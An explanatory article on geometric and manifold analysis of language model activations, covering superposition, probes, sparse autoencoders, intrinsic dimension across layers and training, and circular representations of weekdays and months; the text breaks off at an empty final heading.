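# Geometric and manifold analysis of language model representations

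## What a representation space is and how its shape is measured

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Because the program works only on numbers, it turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and transforms these lists many times before it produces output. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and a list of 4,096 fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture that many dimensions, but distances and angles follow the same formulas as in two or three.

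Geometric analysis of language models studies how these points lie relative to one another. Sometimes they form a recognisable shape. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists loops for the days of the week and smooth curves for the years of history. Geometric analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Researchers hope the shapes will show what a model has learned about a concept, and perhaps help them change what the model does.

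### From a token to an activation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model learns in training and that stays fixed afterward. The embedding passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*). The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation, and activation space is the space in which these vectors are points.

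The usual description of what happens between the layers comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), a group at the AI company Anthropic, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite it. The layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix (a grid of learned numbers), computes something from the result, and adds the outcome back in. After layer ℓ the stream is therefore a plain sum, where h₀ is the embedding:

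h_ℓ = h₀ + (what layer 1 added) + … + (what layer ℓ added)

Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless some layer subtracts it again.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for that token and every earlier one; the better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and add information about the country to the stream at "is". The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result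 back to the original width. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to make its prediction.

If one rotates the whole residual stream and every matrix that touches it to match, the model's output stays exactly the same. A number's position in the activation vector, such as 1,207th, therefore gives it no special meaning. Rotation preserves angles and distances, which is one reason to describe activations geometrically. Inside an attention head, however, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that one can also stretch the queries and shrink the keys to compensate without changing what the model does. The angle between two queries therefore reflects an arbitrary choice of how to write down the weights rather than anything about the model.

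### Directions, and more of them than dimensions

The oldest geometric finding about word vectors is that king − man + woman lands near queen, as if "gender" were an arrow that one could add or subtract. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) generalised this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On their account a model stores each concept, or "feature", as a direction in activation space, and an activation is a sum:

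h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here Wᵢ is the direction for concept i, and xᵢ is how strongly the concept is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The survey also distinguishes a strong version, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. A single clear counterexample disproves the strong version, and several exist, including the weekday loops. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the concept in question.

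A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model plainly has more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which concepts are assigned to directions that overlap slightly. For example, a plane can hold three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is active, at strength 1, a reading along either of the other directions gives −0.5, a false signal that a nonlinear function can remove by turning negative numbers into zero. When two concepts are active at strength 1, however, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if concepts seldom occur together, and the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained fit this pattern. With five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were usually active, and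 represented more of them as they became rarer.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features are active at a time, a vector of roughly k² log m numbers is enough to read off every feature with a simple weighted sum, within a fixed error. Their construction picks the features' directions at random so that any two overlap by less than ε/k, which keeps the total interference from the k active features to at most ε. Because the required width grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer. They also proved that no arrangement does much better than k². These results show that a layer can store this many features, but whether trained models store them this way is an empirical question.

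### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property off an activation with the formula

score = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products. A positive score means yes. To train one, a researcher collects activations from texts with known answers, adjusts w and b until the scores agree with them, and checks the result on fresh texts.

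The direction used to read a concept can differ from the direction the model adds for it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the stream and "happy" adds (1, 1). The right probe for "cat" is w = (1, −1), which gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so a text about a happy cat, at (2, 1), correctly scores 1. Garg and colleagues use a case like this to show that the angle that matters is between one concept's probe and the *other* concepts' directions.

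Results also depend on how the researcher defines the property. Researchers trained a model on move lists from the board game Othello, and linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate. Neel Nanda then trained linear probes to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece", and accuracy reached 99% in a middle layer. The information was already encoded linearly, but as ownership rather than color. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a specified model, layer, concept and set of test inputs, which seems right.

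A probe needs labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not: it is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions chosen out of a very large set. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form, in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step turns the activation h into a long list f of strengths, using a nonlinear function σ such as the one that sets negatives to zero. The second rebuilds the activation as ĥ. Each column of W_dec is one learned direction, called an SAE feature, and Anthropic has trained an SAE with 13 million of them. Training penalises the gap between h and ĥ and, in the common version, also penalises having many nonzero entries in f. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) stresses that meeting this objective is different from recovering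 the structure the model actually has. An SAE builds everything out of directions, so when the true structure is a curve, it tends to break the curve into pieces.

### Manifolds and the distance along them

A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does to somebody standing on it. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one because the angle alone locates any point, even though drawing the circle takes two dimensions. A concept manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which the values of one concept lie in order.

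If the hours of a clock face lie on a circle of radius 1, we can measure the distance between two hours in a straight line across the inside of the circle or along its curve. The circle is a manifold, and the shortest path between two points that stays on the manifold is called a geodesic. The length of that path is the geodesic distance.

| Hours apart | Straight-line distance | Geodesic distance | Midpoint of the straight line, distance from centre |
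|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.14 | 0 |

The straight-line distance and the distance around the clock are almost equal for neighbouring hours. Between twelve and six, the distance around the clock is more than 50% longer, and the midpoint of the straight line is the centre of the clock, which does not represent any hour. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that a straight line approximates the geodesic between nearby points, with an error that depends on curvature, but may fail for distant points. This matters when changing a model's behaviour by moving its activations in straight lines.

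With real activations, nobody knows the curve in advance. A common workaround, used in Isomap, is to link each point to its nearest neighbours and add up the distances along the shortest route through those links. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, can encode geodesic distance, which may offer a shortcut. On the clock face it does so exactly, because the angle between two hours, in radians, is the length of the arc between them.

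Curved representations can be consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the hypothesis's main proponents, conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated two ideas. The first was that concepts are one-dimensional, and the second, which he wanted to keep, was that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circle that represents hours can satisfy the second idea if the angle gives the hour and the distance from zero gives how strongly the text is about that hour.

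The literature also uses "manifold", in the same mathematical sense, for a constraint on how a model computes. Engineers sometimes restrict a model's weights, or the maps that carry vectors from one layer to the next, to a curved set inside the space of all possible matrices. For example, the 2×2 matrices that rotate a plane each have four entries but depend on only one angle, so together they form a closed loop in four-dimensional space. Designers choose such a set in advance, as with the mixing between layers in DeepSeek-V4, so its shape is not evidence of how the model represents something like the hours of the day.

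### Seeing a shape with principal component analysis

To look at a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions, researchers usually begin with principal component analysis (PCA). The method subtracts the average point, finds the direction along which the cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the points on the first two or three directions gives a picture, and the share of the total variance along those directions measures how much of the spread the picture captures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) applies PCA to several concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping enough directions to account for 90% of the variance.

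PCA finds flat spaces, so for a circle tilted at any angle in 4,096 dimensions it returns two directions, even though one number is enough to locate a point on the circle. Anthropic warns against dismissing variation outside the leading directions as noise, since a model may bend a curve into further dimensions to keep neighbouring values apart.

### Present, decodable, used

If the plot shows a ring, that could mean three different things, which papers have often conflated. The shape may be *present*, meaning that the average activations for each value fall on a ring and a ring fits them better than rival shapes do. It may be *decodable*, meaning that one can read the value from the position of a new activation. Or the model may *use* it, meaning that changing the position changes the output to match.

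Some curve will always fit the activations, so showing that a particular shape is present requires comparing it with alternatives. Kumar and colleagues fit several named shapes to activations from arithmetic problems and accept one only if the data are about 150 times more probable under it than under a smooth, non-repeating trend. Researchers use probes to test whether a quantity can be decoded, but probes succeed easily. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can score well by detecting the 21.

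Neither test touches the output. In the terms of Lee and colleagues, a probe examines the road from the input to the activation, and use concerns the road from the activation to the answer. A perfect probe is compatible with a model whose later layers ignore the information entirely. Only an intervention, a change to activations during a run, bears on that. A researcher can ablate a subspace, replacing the part of the activation inside it by its average, or patch it, replacing that part by the corresponding part from another run:

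h → h + P(h′ − h)

where h′ is the activation from the other run and P keeps only the component inside the chosen subspace. If the answer moves towards the other run's answer, and swapping random subspaces of the same size does much less, the model depends on what was there.

Probing and patching sometimes disagree. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects flipped the prediction, even though probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

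Kumar and colleagues give the best idea of the scale of the problem. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three models, and tested both whether a shape was present and whether it belonged to the concept under study or came from a related one. The concept was decodable in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. They ran the later tests on 1,330 combinations, including repeats with the data prepared differently, and only 46 passed every test. That number is probably too low, because the thresholds were strict and the count depends on which related concepts the researchers listed, but the gap is still large. Ablating the directions that a shape occupied lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for ablating the whole subspace that the probe had found.

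Goodfire found a clearer example in a much simpler system, a small network that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley. The network represented the car's position along a curve in its activations. Moving an activation along this curve made the car in the predicted pictures roll smoothly over the hills, while moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the pictures or made the car jump.

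Interventions also have weaknesses. A swap can produce an activation that never occurs in ordinary use and trigger a pathway that is normally inactive. Comparison with random subspaces does not rule this out. A successful intervention also does not prove that researchers have found the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that can make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, including curved ones, that nobody has found.

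## The dimension of the whole space across layers and training

The circle formed by the hours of the day is the shape of one concept. Researchers can also run thousands of unrelated texts through a model, collect the activations at one layer, and estimate how many dimensions they occupy together. This number doesn't identify any concept, but anyone with the model's weights can compute it without labels at every layer and every stage of training.

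### Two ways of counting dimensions

The most common estimator of intrinsic dimension, TwoNN (for "two nearest neighbours"), uses only distances. For each activation, let r₁ be the distance to the nearest other activation and r₂ the distance to the second nearest. With N activations, the estimate is

d = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose four activations have ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 1.1 and 2.0. The logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.10 and 0.69, which add up to 1.38, and 4/1.38 is about 2.9. The cloud looks roughly three-dimensional, although a real estimate needs thousands of activations.

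The formula works because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by four and the volume of a ball by eight. In many dimensions, even a slight increase in radius adds a lot of volume, so r₂ tends to be only slightly larger than r₁. If the activations lie evenly around each point, the average of log(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, and the formula inverts that average to estimate d. GRIDE, a generalisation described in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th.

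Effective rank starts from spread instead of distance. One subtracts the average activation and computes the singular values of the cloud, which are proportional to its spread along each PCA direction. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when the shares are equal. Singular values of 3 and 1 give shares of 0.75 and 0.25, an entropy of 0.56 and an effective rank of about 1.75. Many papers square the singular values first, which turns spreads into variances. In this example, squaring gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.38, so effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable.

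A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but an effective rank of 2, because its points spread equally along two axes. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, warns that such measures need not agree. Rotating activation space changes neither of them, but it can change the result of parallel analysis, which counts the leading PCA directions whose variance exceeds what remains after shuffling each coordinate separately. When Karasan rotated the activations in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged, this count changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases.

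### The rise and fall across layers

Early work on large transformers, the type of network that language models use, includes *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), which measured intrinsic dimension at each layer in models of proteins and images. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues did the same for five language models with 32 layers in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024). They used the activation at the last token of each passage, because only that token can draw on the whole passage. Although each activation had 4,096 numbers, intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten. In four of the models it peaked between layers 6 and 20, then fell.

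The peak shrank sharply when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, and untrained models had no peak, so it depends on something the models learn about language. Simple classifiers for grammar and meaning began to work reasonably well around the peak. Models whose peak started earlier predicted text better, but this comparison included only five models.

Other early studies looked at multiple-choice questions. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) found that intrinsic dimension in Llama 3 8B rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to a peak near layer 16. The peak was 14 for the question alone, 16.5 with five worked examples in the prompt, and 21 after fine-tuning (further training on the task). Although examples and fine-tuning gave similar accuracy, examples made early layers group questions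 by subject, while fine-tuning made late layers group them by answer letter. Joshi and colleagues found a rise and fall across 28 models, usually with the peak close to the layer where the model's answer becomes readable. The pattern isn't universal, since Doimo and colleagues found no peak in Llama 2 7B.

More recent measurements broadly agree. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports TwoNN peaks of about 19 to 22 in six small models, although their activations have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reproduces the peak in the middle layers and finds a second one in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models.

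But Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the rise cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension in the strict sense. A layer can stretch the distance between two activations only by a limited factor, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. For a language model it is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary can produce only separate points.

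In three language models, Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers, which moves their ratio towards 1 and raises the TwoNN estimate of dimension. For example, if r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3, the ratio is 1.5, and TwoNN applied to that single ratio gives 2.5. Adding 4 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.17 and raises the estimate to 6.5. The estimates for the three models also closely followed the entropy of the variances, which is used to calculate effective rank, so the rise probably reflects variance spreading over more directions.

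A long ribbon one millimetre wide looks like a line at the scale of centimetres. If a layer stretches it sideways, it starts to look like a surface, so its estimated dimension can rise from one to two even though the ribbon always had two dimensions. On this reading, an estimate is the number of directions with noticeable spread at a certain scale. It is useful for comparing layers, but it is not the number of variables that a model uses.

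### Scale and sample size

Estimating dimension requires choosing a neighbourhood size. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) explains that estimates from very small neighbourhoods mostly reflect noise, while the curvature of the manifold distorts estimates from very large ones. In that paper, halving or doubling the neighbourhood barely moved the layer at which dimension peaked. The choice mattered more in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), where the correlation between dimension and performance on new data was strong for small neighbourhoods but weakened and sometimes changed sign for larger ones.

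A difference in intrinsic dimension between two sets of activations can reflect how many different words each set contains, rather than how rich the words' meanings are. The clearest example comes from *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026), which compared 10,000 activations for nouns with 10,000 for prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension at nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 activations per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

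The reason is that activations for the same word cluster together, so the noun and preposition estimates measured different quantities. The first comparison had about four activations per noun, so most of a noun's 128 nearest neighbours had to be other nouns, and the estimate measured how nouns differ from one another. With over 200 activations per preposition, the neighbours could all be the same word, and the estimate measured how context changes one preposition.

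Osman and colleagues derived that the switch begins at N/k different words, where N is the number of activations and k is the neighbourhood size. Here that is about 78 words. The prediction held for every neighbourhood size they tried, from 16 to 512, and the same pattern appeared in seven other models. A published dimension therefore means little unless the paper also reports the neighbourhood size, the number of activations and the number of different words.

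### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

These dimension estimates assume that the representations lie on a manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests that assumption on the embeddings of four models by counting how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a manifold of dimension d, the count grows in proportion to r to the power d, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope d. A statistically significant change in the slope is evidence against a smooth manifold around that token.

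A further test allows for a looser structure called a fiber bundle, which can resemble a thick rope. A rope looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away, so a fiber bundle allows the slope to fall as r grows, but not to rise. A significant rise is therefore grounds for rejecting this structure too.

| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fiber bundle (small / large radius) | Median dimension (small / large radius) |
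|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The tests reject the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so in principle one genuine failure is enough to rule it out. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Without this correction, their threshold of 0.001 would produce about 50 false rejections in GPT-2 alone. The tests also assume a limit on curvature, which the researchers set by inspecting plots, so a very sharply curved manifold could fail too. They also argue that the local dimension varies greatly between tokens, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension throughout. Some of that variation may come from the method,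 since dimension estimates depend heavily on scale and sampling.

The tokens that fail these tests are mostly word fragments and tokens that can only begin a word. Some, such as "monitor", have several meanings. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain such tokens to give less stable answers. They proved conditions under which the irregularities carry through to the output, but left the experiment for later work. Their tests cover a model's input embeddings, so a concept such as the days of the week can still lie on a smooth curve in later layers, even if the vocabulary as a whole is not strictly a manifold.

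### Three phases of pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked effective rank during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They studied OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish copies saved during training. They ran 15,000 web passages through each copy, took the last layer's activation at the last token, and computed effective rank from the variances along the PCA directions. They also fitted a power law in which the variance along the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−α). A larger α means the variance is more concentrated in the first few directions. For example, the tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance when α = 1 and a hundredth when α = 2.

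Prediction error fell almost steadily during training, while effective rank went through three phases. It collapsed during a short "warmup" phase, while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was still increasing. It then grew two- to threefold during an "entropy-seeking" phase, and fell again during a "compression-seeking" phase as variance concentrated in the leading directions. This sequence appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, although OLMo-2 7B later went through further expansion and compression.

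To relate the phases to the model's abilities, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a program that finds the longest run of preceding words that also appears in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. Agreement with this program, which they used to measure how much Pythia memorises short phrases, peaked towards the end of the expansion. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options, rose mostly during compression.

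A small mathematical model reproduced all three phases, but only when some tokens were more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Training first separated the common tokens and then expanded the space. When the rare tokens began to separate, no free directions were left, so training reused the existing ones and strengthened the dominant ones most. If either condition was missing, the space expanded and then levelled off. Real language models meet both conditions, which makes this a plausible explanation, but the small model is linear and leaves out most of what a transformer does.

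Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, it had three stages:

| Stage | What the model trains on | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Sample answers to imitate | Rose |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer | Rose |
| Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards | Rewards for answers that a program can check | Fell |

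After the reinforcement learning, the model did better than before on competition mathematics with 16 attempts at each problem but worse with 256, which fits with a narrower range of solutions. The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is weaker. Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations. Copies with more pretraining had higher effective rank and did better on similar conversations and worse on a different set, but longer pretraining changes much else besides effective rank.

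Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational", but they did run one intervention. Keeping only the ten leading directions cut Pythia 1B's accuracy on SciQ from 84% to 23% and OLMo-2 7B's from 97% to 16%, while removing the leading directions made little difference. The models evidently rely on many low-variance directions, which a PCA plot would leave out.

### Collapse and attempts to prevent it

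Anisotropy means that activations point in similar directions instead of all around the space. Researchers usually measure it by the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations, and they describe values near 1 as collapse into a narrow cone. The activations may keep more structure than this description suggests. For example, if a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin is moved 100 units to the right, any two points on it have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but subtracting the average recovers the original circle.

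A single token can also produce an apparent collapse. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied the enormous activations that many models develop in their middle layers at the token marking the start of a text. If one activation is 1,000 times as long as each of 100 others, it accounts for 99.99% of the total squared length, and the entropy is close to zero regardless of the directions of the others. In Llama 3 8B, the entropy normally falls to 0.02 bits, but removing the first MLP's contribution to that token kept it at 0.4 to 0.5 bits. This is why middle layers can look compressed across the tokens of one text and still have their highest intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of many texts.

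Researchers disagree about whether training causes collapse. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, found that tokens' tendency to align in deeper layers was strongest in an untrained Olmo-3 7B and weakened with training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, found that ordinary training lowered effective rank and raised cosine similarity. The two groups measured different things. Liu and colleagues tracked how similarity within a text changes from layer to layer, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the last layer, across many texts.

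Both groups added a term to the training loss, though neither prescribed a shape for any particular concept. Liu and colleagues penalised small angles between the activations of tokens in the same text. When they used this penalty throughout pretraining, the average score across ten language tasks rose by 1.17 points. Zhang and colleagues' method, next implicit token prediction (NITP), trains the last layer to anticipate what an early layer will compute for the next token:

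loss = ordinary loss + λ(1 − cos(P(hₜ), zₜ₊₁))

Here hₜ is the last layer's activation at token t, P is a small extra network, and zₜ₊₁ is the next token's activation at a layer about a fifth of the way up the model. The weight λ is close to 1. In a 9-billion-parameter model, NITP raised the average over 13 benchmarks from 40.3 to 42.9. It added about 2% to the training computation and nothing to the computation needed to run the model. Effective rank was also higher.

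NITP's benefit seems to come from predicting the next token's representation, with less collapse as a side effect, rather than from the higher rank itself. Zhang and colleagues compared three training methods in a 3-billion-parameter model. Ordinary training scored 21.1 on average over five benchmarks, NITP scored 23.6, and a plain penalty on similarity between tokens, used as a control, scored 20.8. The gains that Liu and colleagues got from a spreading penalty are hard to square with this result, although their penalty acted on every layer and they used different models.

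Both losses remain experimental, and no released model is known to use either. The same is true of using dimension profiles to find redundant layers. Cheng and colleagues named pruning, which removes parts of a model to reduce the compute it needs, as a possible application but did not try it. The closest thing to a practical success involves weights rather than activations. Studies found that fine-tuning needs to adjust a model's weights along only a few dimensions, which helped motivate LoRA, a now common fine-tuning method that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank.

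## Weekdays and months on a circle

Intrinsic dimension and effective rank describe everything a layer represents at once. To study a single concept, researchers first have to separate it from the rest. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another.

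### Finding the circles

Without searching for weekdays in particular, Engels and colleagues analysed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and Mistral 7B, a larger model from the French company Mistral. They grouped the SAE features by cosine similarity, because an SAE tends to rebuild the points of a circle from many directions spread around it, and neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's features alone, which removes most other concepts, and plotted the result with PCA.

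About 25,000 GPT-2 features were sorted into 1,000 groups, and roughly half of the groups were inspected by hand. Three showed a clear circular order: weekdays, months, and years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, an inspection of about 2,000 groups found weekdays and months again, but no other obvious cases. The circle usually appears in the second and third PCA directions. The first reflects how strongly the concept is present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

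### One feature or two

A point on a circle has two coordinates, so a defender of the strong linear representation hypothesis could reply that the circle is just two ordinary features plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues allowed for two ways this could be true. The coordinates might vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or the cloud of points might be a mixture of features that never occur together, such as separate directions for different dog breeds.

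The test for independence computes the mutual information between the two coordinates, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, and takes the lowest value over all rotations of the plot. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 leaves only 0.8 and −0.8 for the vertical one, and the coordinates remain dependent however the circle is rotated. The test for a mixture finds the thin straight band that contains the most points. If the cloud consists of two crossing lines, a band along one line contains a large share of the points, while any thin band across a circle misses most of them.

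Multiplying the two scores ranked weekdays 9th of the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the scores put months at 105th. The tests help narrow a search, but they give only a degree of reducibility, and they measure where the points lie rather than how the model uses them.

### Changing the day inside the model

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is".

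| Model | Weekday problems correct (of 49) | Month problems correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle, with day number a at (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7). To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a Thursday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that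 Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

Another test used the plane that the SAE found in layer 8 of Mistral. The researchers subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. In layer 8, the SAE's plane gave −2.01, slightly weaker than the −2.58 from a probe trained on the task. When they applied the same plane and probe in layer 6, the plane gave −2.32 and the probe about 0.03. The SAE's plane therefore doesn't look like an artefact of fitting a probe to one layer.

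These experiments show that the plane encodes the day of the week and that later layers depend on it, but not that the model adds days by rotating around the circle. Seven points in a scrambled order could pass the same swapping test if later layers could distinguish them. Llama, for instance, appears to compute "six months after August" by ordinary base-ten addition rather than by rotation.

### Why similarity alone draws a circle

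Suppose that the similarity between two weekdays depends only on how far apart they are: 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbours, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart, the maximum in a seven-day week. The first rows of the similarity matrix are

Monday: 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6
Tuesday: 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3

and so on. Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

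The PCA coordinates of the days come from the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are lists of seven numbers that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and a larger eigenvalue means more spread in that direction. For a circulant matrix the eigenvectors are waves. Take the list whose entry for day j is cos(2πkj/7), a wave that rises and falls k times a week. In the row for day j, the days d places ahead and d places behind have the same similarity, and

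cos(2πk(j+d)/7) + cos(2πk(j−d)/7) = 2 cos(2πkd/7) · cos(2πkj/7)

The result is the original entry times a number that doesn't depend on j. Adding up the contributions gives the eigenvalue:

λₖ = 1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.2 cos(6πk/7)]

The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. These waves are known as Fourier modes.

| Waves per week (k) | Eigenvalue | Eigenvectors | Share of variance after centring |
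|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2 | 11% |

The wave with k = 0 is constant and represents the mean, which PCA subtracts. The first two components are then the cosine and sine of the wave that completes one cycle per week. Plotting one against the other places the days on a circle, with day j at an angle of 2πj/7.

The derivation assumes only that similarity falls off smoothly with distance around the week. If every pair of different days were equally similar, the six remaining eigenvalues would be equal, and the top two principal components need not show a circle. But nearby days are plausibly more similar than distant ones, which is enough to produce the circle whether or not any later layer uses it. So a circle in a PCA plot is not evidence that the model computes with a circle.

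The faster waves are also visible in the weekday and month loops from Mistral 7B. Modell and colleagues plotted these loops in three dimensions and found that they rise and fall along the third dimension, which the usual two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

### Where the similarity comes from

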